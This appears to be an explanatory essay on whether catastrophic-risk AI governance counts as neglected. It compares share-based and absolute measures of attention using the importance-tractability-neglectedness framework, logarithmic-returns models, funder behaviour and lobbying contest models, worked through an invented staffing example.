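# Measuring the neglect of catastrophic AI governance by share of attention or by absolute attention

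## What it means to call catastrophic AI governance neglected

AI governance is the work of deciding how people may build and use artificial intelligence. It includes laws, technical standards, government agencies and company policies, and the research and lobbying behind them. Catastrophic-risk governance is the part that aims to prevent mass-casualty or civilisation-scale harm from AI, including the loss of human control over AI systems. Many people who do this work call it neglected, while others doubt that the word still fits because the work has grown so fast. Often one side is measuring the share of all AI policy work that goes to catastrophic risk, and the other is measuring the total amount of work on catastrophic risk.

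The same change in staffing can make a problem less neglected by one measure and more neglected by the other. Suppose AI policy employs 1,000 people, 100 of whom work on catastrophic risk. A few years later the field has 5,000 people, 250 of whom work on catastrophic risk. Their number has grown 2.5-fold, while their share has halved from 10% to 5%. Someone who looks at absolute numbers will conclude that the problem is less neglected, because a newcomer now joins 250 colleagues instead of 100. Someone who looks at shares will conclude that it is more neglected, because fewer than one in twenty-five of the 4,000 new jobs went to the field's gravest risk.

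### The framework and its formula

"Neglected" here is a semi-technical term from philanthropy. In 2013 GiveWell Labs, a side project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked for promising causes for major donors. *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2013) listed the questions to ask of each cause: what the problem is, what interventions are possible, and who else is working on it. The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework grew out of these questions. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do, tractability is how readily extra work makes progress, and neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 (GiveWell, 2014) and is now a separate funder called Coefficient Giving.

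The number of people already working on a problem matters because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals get worse ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver*, the 100th person to work on a problem will probably make a much larger difference than the 10,000th.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, also turned the checklist into arithmetic. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *ITN framework* (2022) credits the formal definitions to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked them out in late 2014. A forum post, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), describes the step that brought the organisation's own scoring into line. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability and had until then scored qualitatively, became the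 percentage of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. With importance renamed "scale", the formula is:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}}_{\text{scale}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ increase in resources}}}_{\text{solvability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ increase in resources}}{\text{extra person}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

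Multiplying the ratios cancels "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving the good that one more person does, which is the marginal return.

Suppose that solving each percentage point of the problem does 1,000 units of good, and that doubling the staff would solve ten points, or roughly a tenth of a point for every 1% of extra staff. With 100 people already at work, one recruit is a 1% increase and does 1,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 100 units of good. With 250 people at work, one recruit is a 0.4% increase and does 40 units. The marginal return falls by a factor of 2.5, the same factor by which the staff has grown.

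The neglectedness ratio is simpler than it looks. If a problem already has $R$ people, one more person raises the total by the fraction

$$\frac{1}{R}$$

and that is the entire term. $R$ is the number of people on the problem itself, so the other 4,750 AI policy staff appear nowhere in it. The field could hold 300 people or 50,000, and the neglectedness of the part with 250 would come out the same.

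The calculation assumes that a doubling has the same effect, ten points, at 100 people and at 250. Economists call this logarithmic returns, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is approximately right. The calculation also holds the stakes constant. If growth elsewhere in AI policy changes how much a doubling achieves, or coincides with a change in the stakes, then the rest of the field does affect the marginal return, but through solvability or scale rather than through the $1/R$ term.

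For everyday use, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* replaces the ratios with scores on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten. A problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8 for neglectedness, and one with 1,000 scores 6. The growth from 100 to 250 staff lowers the score for catastrophic-risk governance from 8 to about 7.2, which is a small change compared with the gaps between problems. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world spends about 300 billion dollars a year on global health and under 100 million on ending factory farming, a difference of about seven points.

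### Four meanings of one word

So far, "neglected" has meant that a problem receives few resources. An absolute count of people or money measures neglect in this sense, and in the invented field that count went up.

Many writers instead call a problem neglected when it receives fewer resources than it warrants. This was the original wording. Karnofsky wanted causes where philanthropic funding was "unusually low relative to the importance, tractability, and opportunities" around the problem. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* still asks whether a cause gets "adequate" attention. In its example, cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets roughly 100 times the research funding, which works out at about twelve times as much per death. Even 80,000 Hours, the source of the absolute formula, uses the relative sense in its *80000 Hours Starter Guide* (2022),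 which describes issues that get hundreds of times less attention "relative to how big and solvable they seem".

Measuring this kind of neglect requires the ratio of resources to need. Suppose the invented field's catastrophic risk called for 200 people at the start and, because AI systems have become more dangerous, calls for 1,000 now. Coverage has then dropped from 50% to 25%, so the problem is more neglected even though the staff grew. If the need stayed at 200, the field has gone from having half the people it needed to having 50 more than it needs. The share of AI policy jobs fell from 10% to 5% in both cases, so the share doesn't distinguish them. It would be a fair proxy for coverage only if the rest of AI policy grew in proportion to the danger. That might be roughly true, since more capable AI prompts more policy work of every kind, but it could be badly wrong if most of the new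 staff were hired to deal with school homework and copyright.

Calling a cause neglected can also mean that society values it less than you do. In 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), Paul Christiano argued that if you care about some outcome K times more than society does, you should expect work on it to be about K times as effective, by your own values, as other investments. This follows if society spends its money so that the last dollar spent on each cause buys equal value by society's standards. For example, suppose K is 10 and a million dollars buys either a basket of ordinary public goods or ten units of risk reduction, which society values equally. You value a single unit as much as the basket, so a million dollars spent on risk reduction buys what you count as ten baskets.

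This version requires an exchange rate between risk reduction and other goods, meaning how much of those goods society will give up for a given reduction in risk. Christiano suggests estimating it from simple cases, such as what people already pay to avoid deaths and property damage in ordinary disasters. A share of AI policy jobs is weak evidence of this rate at best, because if funders fill 250 posts out of 5,000, that number depends not only on what they value but also on what they think they can achieve and who applied.

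One of the argument's limits matters a good deal for governance. The argument covers projects that society is almost willing to fund. If a regulation's costs and benefits nearly balance by ordinary values, society would accept it but nobody would push for it, and the formula implies an infinite return for anyone who cares more about the benefit. Christiano concedes that the analysis breaks down there, but he still thinks the effect is real and gives people with unusual values an extra reason to pursue regulatory change. He leaves open how large that reason is, partly because the right comparison is with the least committed funder who still finds the cause worthwhile, and that person may care nearly as much as you do.

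Some authors instead define neglectedness as the marginal return itself. The forum post *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* defines it as how much good an additional person would do. Oesterheld, in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (2017), considers a similar definition, on which extra resources would go to more promising interventions. Oesterheld regards the head count and the difference in values as proxies that are easier to measure but relevant only so far as they track the marginal return. That seems logically right, but this definition makes "neglected" a poor word to use in an argument, since anyone who uses it this way has already assumed that more effort would pay off.

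### Which effort, on which problem

Any count of the people working on a problem depends on whose work is included. 80,000 Hours separates direct effort, by groups consciously trying to solve the problem, from indirect effort, by groups with other goals whose work also helps. In its example, few laboratories study how to prevent ageing as such, but much biomedical research answers related questions, and most of the progress has probably come from that research.

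AI policy has the same structure. A team that writes audit rules for hiring software may create the inspection powers that a regulator later uses on dangerous models. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and adjusts for indirect effort under solvability, because doubling the direct staff will solve less if people working indirectly have already tried the promising ideas. It also allows weighting all effort by how well it targets the problem, provided that the same weights are used for both neglectedness and solvability.

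If each of the other AI policy staff in the invented field incidentally does 5% as much for catastrophic risk as a specialist does, the weighted effort rises from 100 + 45 = 145 to 250 + 237.5 = 487.5. That is growth of about 3.4 times, compared with 2.5 times for the specialists alone. So if the rest of the field helps even slightly, the growth that halved the share also made the problem less neglected than the specialist count suggests. A low share could mean the opposite only if the rest of the field contributed nothing to the cause or hindered it.

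The count also depends on how broadly one defines the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to do better than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. On its scale, the invented AI policy field, with 5,000 people, scores about 4.6 for neglectedness, while the catastrophic-risk part scores 7.2. A subproblem with five people working on it, such as the loss-of-control provisions in one country's law, scores 10.6, and one with nobody working on it has an infinite score. The safeguard is to judge scale and neglectedness for the same problem, because solving a narrower problem is also worth less. People break this rule when they combine the staff count for one part of AI risk with the stakes of the whole.

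Catastrophic-risk governance therefore needs a fixed definition. The dangers it covers are fairly uncontroversial. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* lists loss of control over advanced AI, its use to build biological weapons, its use by a few people to seize lasting power, and the chance that a race for it starts a war between great powers. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* adds AI systems that break into computer networks on their own. Rules, institutions, research and advocacy aimed at these harms count as direct effort. Work on privacy, bias, copyright or jobs does not, though some of it may help indirectly. Technical research on making AI systems safe is aimed at the same dangers but is not governance, so the number of safety researchers doesn't show how many people work on governance.

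### A share of what?

Anyone who relies on a share has to pick a denominator, and several are in circulation:

- AI policy staff, which shows how one profession divides its time.
- AI bills, which shows what legislators choose to write about. A wave of bills on deepfakes will push the catastrophic share down even if no one has dropped a catastrophic-risk bill.
- AI research spending, which sets work on the danger against the work that may be creating it.
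- All public spending, against which nearly everything in AI policy looks tiny.

Even the scope of "AI governance" is unsettled. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *AI governance* defines it as the study of norms, policies and institutions that can help humanity through the transition to advanced AI. Catastrophic risk is close to the centre of the subject under that definition, so its share would be large. If the definition included every rule about chatbots in classrooms, the people working on catastrophic risk would be a very small share of the field.

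The forum post *Everything is neglected* applies this point to comparisons in general. Every area has a better-resourced neighbour, so a campaigner can always find a denominator that makes a cause look neglected. Measuring the shortfall from an ideal doesn't help either, because nearly every charitable cause gets less than it ideally should. The post recommends comparing only the options a donor is choosing between, as specifically as possible. A lawyer deciding between a job on catastrophic risk and one on AI and copyright would compare what one more lawyer would achieve in each, and would not need the 5% figure.

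Still, there is a case for citing shares. 80,000 Hours compares the roughly 1,000 people researching AI alignment and control with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies invest each year in making AI more powerful. It doesn't say whether its argument depends on the absolute number or the contrast. Unlike the copyright example, this contrast has a reason behind it, since spending on more powerful AI plausibly makes the problem larger or brings it closer, so a safety effort that grows more slowly may be falling behind. A similar argument could apply to AI policy if the other 4,750 people compete with the 250 for ministers' time. Both arguments rely on claims about how the larger total affects the problem, and those claims need their own evidence.

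Others would give any measure of neglect less weight. The forum writer Arepo, in *Against neglectedness* (2017), found little justification for the value that 80,000 Hours and its allies placed on neglectedness. In 2022 William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, went further with Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder and replaced neglectedness with "leverage" (see the *ITN framework* entry). Leverage is the effect of existing work on the value of additional work, which can be positive. Coefficient Giving keeps the criterion but now puts more weight on importance, and will fund crowded fields when the stakes are high enough. 80,000 Hours itself accepts that a low count is a good sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons. A problem may have only 250 people working on it because the world has overlooked it, or because another person would find nothing useful to do.

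## When extra effort depends on the total and when on the share

A donor choosing between AI policy and malaria needs to know how many people already work on each problem. A manager dividing a fixed AI policy budget can work with shares. Both conclusions follow from the same simple model, which assumes logarithmic returns.

### The logarithmic model

Suppose a field contains several areas, and area $i$ has $x_i$ people. Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of an area's staff adds the same amount of value, so the value of all the work in the field is

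$$V = \sum_i w_i \ln(x_i)$$

The weight $w_i$ combines the scale and solvability terms of 80,000 Hours' formula. It is large if progress in the area matters a great deal or comes easily. Doubling the staff of area $i$ adds $w_i \ln 2$, or about $0.69\,w_i$. One extra person adds the slope of the curve, which is the marginal return:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i} = \frac{w_i}{x_i}$$

*Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on how the shape of returns should affect giving, derives the same expression for a single problem. It also warns that the result may look inevitable but depends on assuming the logarithm.

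To bring in shares, let $X$ be the staff of the whole field and $s_i = x_i/X$ the share that works in area $i$. Then $x_i = s_iX$, and

$$\frac{w_i}{x_i} = \frac{w_i}{s_i} \times \frac{1}{X}$$

The factor $1/X$ is the same for every area in the field, so it cancels when you compare two areas of AI policy, leaving only the weights and shares. It doesn't cancel when you compare an area of AI policy with malaria. You then need the actual number of people, because a 5% share could mean 50 people or 5,000.

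The model also gives the best way to divide a fixed staff. As long as one area has a higher marginal return than another, moving a person towards it adds value, so at the best split $w_i/x_i$ has the same value everywhere. Call that value $\lambda$. Then $x_i = w_i/\lambda$, and adding up all the areas gives $X = \sum_j w_j/\lambda$. Dividing one by the other leaves

$$s_i^{*} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

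An area with a tenth of the total weight should have a tenth of the staff, whether the field employs 1,000 people or 50,000. The marginal return at the best split is $\sum_j w_j/X$, which falls as the field grows. So a field can divide its staff perfectly and still be a poor place for additional money because it is already large.

### From 100 specialists to 250

In the invented field, catastrophic-risk staff grew from 100 to 250 while the rest of AI policy grew from 900 to 4,750. If both areas have a weight of 1, one more catastrophic-risk specialist adds 1/100 = 0.010 at the start and 1/250 = 0.004 afterwards, a fall of 60%. The catastrophic-risk share halved, which doubled $w/s$ from 10 to 20, but the whole field grew fivefold, which cut $1/X$ to a fifth, so the value of one more specialist fell to 2 × 1/5 = 0.4 of what it was.

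Over the same period, the return on one more person in the rest of the field fell 81%, from 1/900 to 1/4,750. One more person used to add 9 times as much value in catastrophic-risk work as in the rest of AI policy, and now adds 19 times as much. A donor who can get a return of 0.006 per person from a cause outside AI should have preferred catastrophic risk before the growth and should prefer the other cause now. But a lawyer who will work in AI policy regardless has a stronger reason than before to choose catastrophic risk.

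The ratio of 19 compares two returns that have both shrunk, so it's easy to read too much into it. Moving one person from the rest of the field into catastrophic AI governance added 0.0089 at the start and adds 0.0038 now. A campaign that persuades AI policy staff to switch therefore gains 57% less per person, even though the ratio has grown.

The gain from redividing the whole field has grown. With equal weights, the best split is half and half. Moving to that split from a 10% share adds 1.02 units of value, as much as 1.5 doublings of one area's staff. Moving to it from a 5% share adds 1.66 units, as much as 2.4 doublings. This gain depends on the share and not on the size of the field.

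The equal weights are also invented. If the rest of AI policy (privacy, copyright, employment and so on) deserves nine times the weight of catastrophic risk, the ratio starts at 1 and rises to 2.1, so the field began with the right balance and ended up with too few catastrophic-risk specialists. If the rest deserves 19 times the weight, the ratio starts at 0.47 and rises to 1, so the field began with too many of these specialists and the falling share corrected this. The ratio grows by a factor of 2.1 whatever the weights are. With fixed weights, a falling share always strengthens the case for moving people towards catastrophic risk, but you can't tell from the share alone whether anyone should move.

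### Slower returns, indirect effort and rising stakes

Returns may diminish more slowly than the logarithm implies. A common generalisation makes the marginal return $w\,x^{-\eta}$, where $\eta = 1$ is the logarithmic case and a smaller $\eta$ means that returns fall more slowly as staff grows. With $\eta = 0.5$, the growth in staff from 100 to 250 cuts the marginal return by 37% instead of 60%, and the ratio of that return to the marginal return in the rest of the field rises from 3 to 4.4.

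The right value of $\eta$ depends on how many less good opportunities there are beyond the best ones. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives it for opportunities that follow a power law, with a few excellent ones and many mediocre ones. If halving your standards doubles the total amount you could usefully spend, returns are logarithmic ($\eta = 1$). If it quadruples that amount, $\eta$ is 0.5. According to the same post, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used 0.375 in 2021 to model its funding of GiveWell's recommendations, but has described returns to its grantmaking as logarithmic by default.

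A commenter on *Against much financial risk tolerance* gives a reason why $\eta$ might be well below 1, using the example of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. Even if each household has logarithmic returns to money, the charity can spread a bigger budget over more regions instead of giving more to the same families, so its overall returns diminish more slowly. The same may be partly true of catastrophic-risk governance, because a specialist who would be the thirtieth in Washington could be the first in another capital.

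The rule about shares holds for any value of $\eta$, but only if every area has the same value. Suppose catastrophic-risk work has logarithmic returns, the rest of AI policy has $\eta = 0.5$, and the original 100 and 900 were the best possible split. When the field reaches 5,000, the best split is about 230 and 4,770, so the actual share of 5% would be slightly above the ideal 4.6%. Open Philanthropy dealt with the same effect in its planning for 2022, when it reasoned that its GiveWell budget should respond more than proportionally to a change in the value of its assets, and its less elastic areas less than proportionally.

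Indirect effort has the opposite effect. If each person in the rest of the field does 2% as much for catastrophic risk as a specialist does, the effective staff grows from 118 to 345, and the marginal return of a new specialist's work on catastrophic risk falls by 66%. At 10%, the effective staff grows from 190 to 725, and the return falls by 74%. If everyone in AI policy contributed as much as a specialist, the division between specialists and others would no longer matter, and the return would fall by 80%, in inverse proportion to the size of the whole field.

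All of these falls assume that $w$ stayed the same. If the danger has grown, $w$ has probably grown too. In the basic case it would have to rise 2.5 times to keep $w/x$ where it was, and the other cases need different increases:

| Assumption | Fall in marginal return as specialists grow from 100 to 250 | Rise in $w$ that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, specialists only | 60% | 2.5 times |
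| $\eta = 0.5$, specialists only | 37% | 1.6 times |
| $\eta = 0.375$, specialists only | 29% | 1.4 times |
| Logarithmic, rest of field counts 2% | 66% | 2.9 times |
| Logarithmic, rest of field counts 10% | 74% | 3.8 times |

A rise of 2.5 times is plausible. It would follow if the chance of a catastrophe that governance could prevent went from 2% to 5% and nothing else changed. Greater danger doesn't always raise $w$, though, because $w$ also includes how much each doubling of effort achieves. If AI has become more dangerous and harder to govern, the two changes could cancel out.

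*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* suggests a limit to that second effect. If each doubling of resources solves 10% of a problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need a thousandfold increase in resources for the same progress, and one ten times more tractable would be solved entirely by a single doubling. The post argues that few problems that people seriously consider fall outside those limits, but a factor of 2.5 still fits easily within them.

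If $w$ for catastrophic risk rises 2.5 times and the weight on everything else stays the same, the total number of specialists no longer weakens the case for adding another, and the best share rises from 50% to 71%. So people who say the field has become more neglected despite its growth may be making a claim about $w$, which a count of AI policy jobs doesn't measure.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

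The main theoretical argument comes from Cotton-Barratt, who asked how to value work on a problem when nobody knows how hard it is. In the model, effort achieves nothing until the total reaches the problem's difficulty, $D$, when the problem is solved all at once. People are unsure of $D$ even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test of this uncertainty, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing $D$.

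A simple way to represent such uncertainty is to spread belief evenly over the logarithm of $D$, between a lower limit $a$ and an upper limit $b$. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches $z$ is then

$$\frac{\ln(z/a)}{\ln(b/a)}$$

Say the solution will take somewhere between 10 and 100,000 person-years. Going from 100 to 200 person-years has a 7.5% chance of solving the problem, and so does going from 10,000 to 20,000. The chance that one additional person-year will solve the problem is proportional to $1/z$, which is the neglectedness term again.

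This is the estimate before anyone has started. After $z$ person-years without success, you know that the problem isn't one of the easy ones, and the chance of success per extra person-year becomes $1/(z\ln(b/z))$. If past effort grows from 100 to 250 person-years, the return now falls by 54% instead of 60%, because the difficulties that remain possible cover a narrower range.

In Cotton-Barratt's model, a problem yields nothing until the last piece is in place, yet the expected returns to work on it still diminish, because the chance that the next hour will solve it keeps shrinking. A common objection to diminishing returns is that every hour spent on such a problem is worth the same. That would be true if everyone knew in advance how many hours the problem would take.

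The variable $z$ measures all effort to date, whereas a headcount measures effort per year. Cotton-Barratt shows in a follow-up when each measure matters. For a sole funder, the benefit of spending a dollar now instead of next year is $kB/z$, where $B$ is the yearly benefit of having a solution and $k$ measures tractability. If other funders will keep spending regardless, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by $1/R$ years, where $R$ is annual spending at the time of success.

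Under steady exponential growth, total effort and annual effort rise by the same factor, so headcount is enough to track either. Under uneven growth, they can rise by different factors. If a field had 100 people for a decade and 150 more joined last year, annual effort has risen by 150%, but total effort has risen by only 25%, from 1,000 to 1,250 person-years.

Both versions assume that a solution brings benefits every year and that more effort makes it arrive sooner. Cotton-Barratt mentions breaking a cipher to read a single message as a case that needs different treatment. Catastrophic-risk governance resembles the cipher in one respect, because rules adopted after the catastrophe are of little use. With a deadline, success depends on whether total effort reaches $D$ in time, and that total includes work by people not yet hired. Someone who expects 250 specialists to become 2,000 before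 the danger peaks should already treat the problem as more crowded than a field of 250.

Cotton-Barratt did not set out to reproduce the ITN framework, and takes the resemblance as some evidence that the framework is robust. This is a fair inference, but the support is theoretical. In a comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, Cotton-Barratt calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem's structure. COVID vaccines are a counterexample to logarithmic returns. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million had no real chance of producing and distributing a vaccine for billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion did.

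The empirical support comes mostly from research fields. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* cites mathematics, where a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures were resolved each year while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* tested a law of logarithmic returns on publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The data fitted the law except in the early phases of each discipline, so it may not hold for AI governance, which is a young field.

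Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a search in which some lines of inquiry are many orders of magnitude more promising than others. If you can recognise the best ones and follow them first, later work adds so little that total progress has a ceiling. Progress would still look much like a logarithm over a wide range of effort, so even a good logarithmic fit to past data wouldn't establish whether returns are logarithmic or worse.

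None of this evidence concerns policy work. Cotton-Barratt lists political lobbying as a possible problem of unknown difficulty, and trying to get a first treaty on dangerous AI seems to qualify. Reading every AI bill that the fifty state legislatures introduce is a different kind of task, because the hundredth bill takes about as much work as the first. The number of people already reading bills hardly affects how much an extra person adds, until the bills run out. Opposition and voting thresholds can change how progress depends on effort in other ways.

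### When other funders have already done the sums

So far the staff numbers have been independent of the weights, as if people were assigned to areas of AI policy at random, but real funders choose areas for reasons. Suppose they all share your values, know what you know and move money to wherever it does most good. They will keep moving it until marginal returns are equal, and then the areas with few people will be the ones with low $w$. A newcomer would then have no reason to favor an area because its funding is low. An area with no funding at all would be worse than the rest, because nobody found even the first dollar worth spending there.

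In a comment on *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Cotton-Barratt describes a similar possibility, that the best remaining opportunities in an efficient altruistic market would all be about equally good. Some funders try to bring this about. Open Philanthropy has named equalising marginal returns as a key framework for its global health and wellbeing portfolio, alongside importance, neglectedness and tractability.

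In the invented field, returns would be equal only if the rest of AI policy had 19 times the weight of catastrophic risk. Someone who had judged the two areas equally important must now decide how much to trust the funders' judgement. Catastrophic-risk work is 19 times as good at the margin if the funders have no relevant information, and only equally good if they know everything. A person who trusts their own judgement and the funders' equally might take the geometric mean of 19 and 1, about 4.4.

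The funders of AI policy as a whole probably don't deserve that much trust on this question. Companies hire policy staff to protect their business, unions to protect jobs, and agencies to carry out their legal duties. Their hiring mostly reflects these goals and is little evidence of hidden knowledge about catastrophic risk. The objection is much stronger among funders of catastrophic-risk work, who are more likely to share goals and exchange information. If they have looked at a proposal and not funded it, a newcomer should ask why before treating the gap as an opportunity.

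The best sign of a real opportunity is neglect that has an explanation other than low value. Christiano's version of neglectedness offers one such explanation, since a gap between your values and society's would leave good work undone even if everyone were well informed. Ignorance or bad incentives among funders would also leave good work undone.

This objection also applies to naive readings of growth. The 60% fall is correct only if $w$ stayed constant. But careful funders may have raised the number of specialists from 100 to 250 because they saw more danger or better openings, in which case $w$ rose along with $x$.

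### Start-up costs

Returns may not diminish from the start, because the first people to work in an area may achieve very little. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) describes finding problems that almost nobody worked on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Although saulius first saw this neglect as an advantage, newcomers to such a problem have to build up the knowledge from scratch, staff an organisation with beginners and win support from people who have never heard of the issue. By contrast, someone who wants to improve suicide hotlines can hire people who already know how to run one.

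The discussion under the post includes an exchange from an 80,000 Hours podcast in which MacAskill applies this to AI. MacAskill thinks returns follow an S-curve, rising at first while people work out what they can usefully do and falling later. Much of the infrastructure for AI work had already been built, which was a reason to stay with it instead of spreading effort over other problems that might be just as important, such as war between great powers.

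The worked example reverses on the steepening part of an S-curve. If value grew with the square of staff up to 300 people, the marginal return would be 2.5 times higher with 250 specialists than with 100. The usual rule of putting each dollar where it does the most good at the margin can also fail here. *Concave and convex altruism* points out that a project with high fixed costs may look worthless for the first dollar but be the best use of the millionth, so donors should either fund it adequately or not at all, and may need to coordinate.

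One reply is that solvability already covers this, since a small addition to a new cause solves very little of it. saulius accepts that the formula is still true by definition but finds it confusing to use for new causes. Another commenter proposes measuring the percentage increase for an investment of a particular size. Set-up costs might use up a grant that pays for one person but not a grant that pays for ten.

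That seems the right fix. It matters most for the narrow subproblems that score highest for neglectedness, such as the loss-of-control provisions in a country where nobody works on them. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* researched adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisation to fund. Still, saulius regards start-up costs as a minor argument that the value of learning about a new cause can outweigh. A field with 100 or 250 full-time specialists has also presumably covered many of its start-up costs already.

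### Whether neglectedness is needed at all

To find the marginal return, some critics would skip neglectedness and estimate the return directly. They argue that because the terms in 80,000 Hours' formula cancel, anyone who can fill in all three has already made that estimate, and that multiplying and dividing by any other quantity would give the same answer. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* agrees that the formula by itself holds for any returns curve and therefore isn't informative about the value of future work. The formula becomes informative when you add the assumption that importance and tractability stay constant as resources grow, which produces the logarithm.

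The research team at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, responded by defining tractability as the percentage of a problem solved per additional unit of resources, which makes neglectedness one of several influences on tractability. The researcher first ranks problems by their importance relative to the resources they already receive. The researcher then judges whether differences in everything else that affects progress, including political opposition, incentives and the need for coordination, are big enough to overturn the ranking.

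For the invented field, the first step gives the same 60% drop if importance hasn't changed. The later steps might reverse that drop, for instance if governments have become much more willing to act. This method doesn't produce a single precise score, which is arguably more honest. But its initial ranking still relies on diminishing returns, and a problem with no resources still gets an infinite value. A single poor person whom no charity has reached would rank first, even if helping that person cost as much as helping anyone else.

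The case for using three separate factors is practical. Hardly anyone can say how much one more lawyer would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. It's somewhat easier to guess what doubling the whole effort would accomplish, count the people now working on it and divide, and each guess can be checked separately. Cotton-Barratt does this for nuclear fusion, assuming 5 billion dollars of annual spending, a trillion dollars of annual benefit and an even chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times larger. The result is about 22 dollars of benefit per dollar spent, which is rough but good enough to justify a closer look.

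For a specific job or grant, a direct estimate is better than a field-wide average, which leaves out how well a person suits the work. That fit can easily outweigh a factor of 2.5. But even the direct estimate has to include what would happen otherwise. If a legislative committee is considering hiring a technical adviser on dangerous AI models, the value of taking the post depends on whether another qualified person would take it, which is more likely if there are 250 specialists than if there are 100.

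## How opposition and voting thresholds change the answer

In the logarithmic model, nobody tries to undo anyone else's work. But people who lobby for a law, unlike mathematicians trying to prove a theorem, often have to outspend rivals who want them to fail. The law also passes or fails as a whole. Opposition and this all-or-nothing outcome both change what a small share or small total of attention implies about the value of extra effort.

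### The Tullock contest

Economists call such a fight a contest. Each side's effort raises its own chance of winning and lowers the other side's. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, traces the models back to Tullock's work on rent-seeking, the pursuit of favours from government, in 1967 and 1980, and to Becker's work on lobbying in 1983. In the simplest version, if supporters of a bill spend $x$ and opponents spend $y$, the bill's chance of passing is

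$$p = \frac{x}{x+y}$$

The marginal return is what one more unit of the supporters' spending adds to this chance:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = \frac{y}{(x+y)^2} = \frac{1-s}{T}$$

Here $s$ is the supporters' share of all the money in the fight, and $T$ is the two sides' total. The share and the total both matter, as a few cases show:

| Supporters' spending ($x$) | Opponents' spending ($y$) | Supporters' share | Marginal return |
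|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.025 |
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 0.009 |
| 10 | 190 | 5% | 0.00475 |
| 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.0009 |

The supporters spend 10 in each of the top three rows. The logarithmic model would give all three the same return, because its return depends only on $x$. In a contest, the return falls by 81% as the opponents' spending rises from 10 to 190. The bottom row has the same 10% share as the case of 10 against 90, but both sides spend ten times as much, so the return on an extra unit is a tenth as large.

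Since $T = x/s$, the marginal return also equals $s(1-s)/x$. For a given $x$, this is highest when the two sides spend equally. More money adds little if the opponents spend almost nothing, because the supporters have nearly won, and it also has little effect if the opponents spend far more. So supporters whose share drops from 10% to 5% because their opponents spend more should expect less from their next dollar, whereas the usual inference from neglect is that a smaller share means a better opportunity.

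The reason for the drop in share matters, though. If supporters leave, the marginal return rises only slightly. Against opponents who spend 190, cutting the supporters' spending from 10 to 5 raises the return from 0.00475 to 0.0050. For a side this far behind, the return depends mainly on the opponents' spending, $y$, and is roughly $1/y$. Raising the supporters' spending from 10 to 25 lowers the return by only 13%, compared with 60% in the logarithmic model. Crowding is therefore a weak reason not to join an underdog, although strong opposition may be a good reason.

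None of these shares is a share of AI policy jobs. The invented field began with 100 catastrophic-risk specialists and 900 other staff, but many of those staff, such as privacy lawyers, have no particular reason to fight a bill on catastrophic risk, so the field should not be read as the bottom row of the table. The other staff may compete for legislators' time, but that is different from opposing the bill. If all 100 specialists backed a bill and 20 company lobbyists opposed it, the specialists would be 10% of the field but 83% of the people taking a side on the bill.

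### When the other side reacts

The formula holds the opponents' spending fixed, but opponents can respond. Suppose they would lose 1,000 units if the bill passed, and they choose their spending to minimise the sum of that spending and their expected loss. Their best choice is to spend 90 units when supporters spend 10, and about 94 when supporters spend 11. The supporters' extra unit then raises the bill's chance by about 0.5 percentage points, instead of the 0.9 it would add if opponents kept spending 90. If opponents always raised their spending in the same proportion as supporters, extra money from supporters would not change the bill's chance.

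How much spending affects the outcome can also vary. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) reviews a version of the contest that raises each side's spending to a power $\mu$. With $\mu$ near zero, the outcome is a lottery in which spending hardly matters, and with a very large $\mu$ the bigger spender always wins. At $\mu = 2$, supporters who spend 10 against their opponents' 90 have a 1.2% chance of winning and a marginal return of 0.0024. If they double their spending to 20, the marginal return rises to 0.0045. An underdog in this kind of contest gets increasing returns at first, so it may do better to concentrate its money on one bill than to spread it over several.

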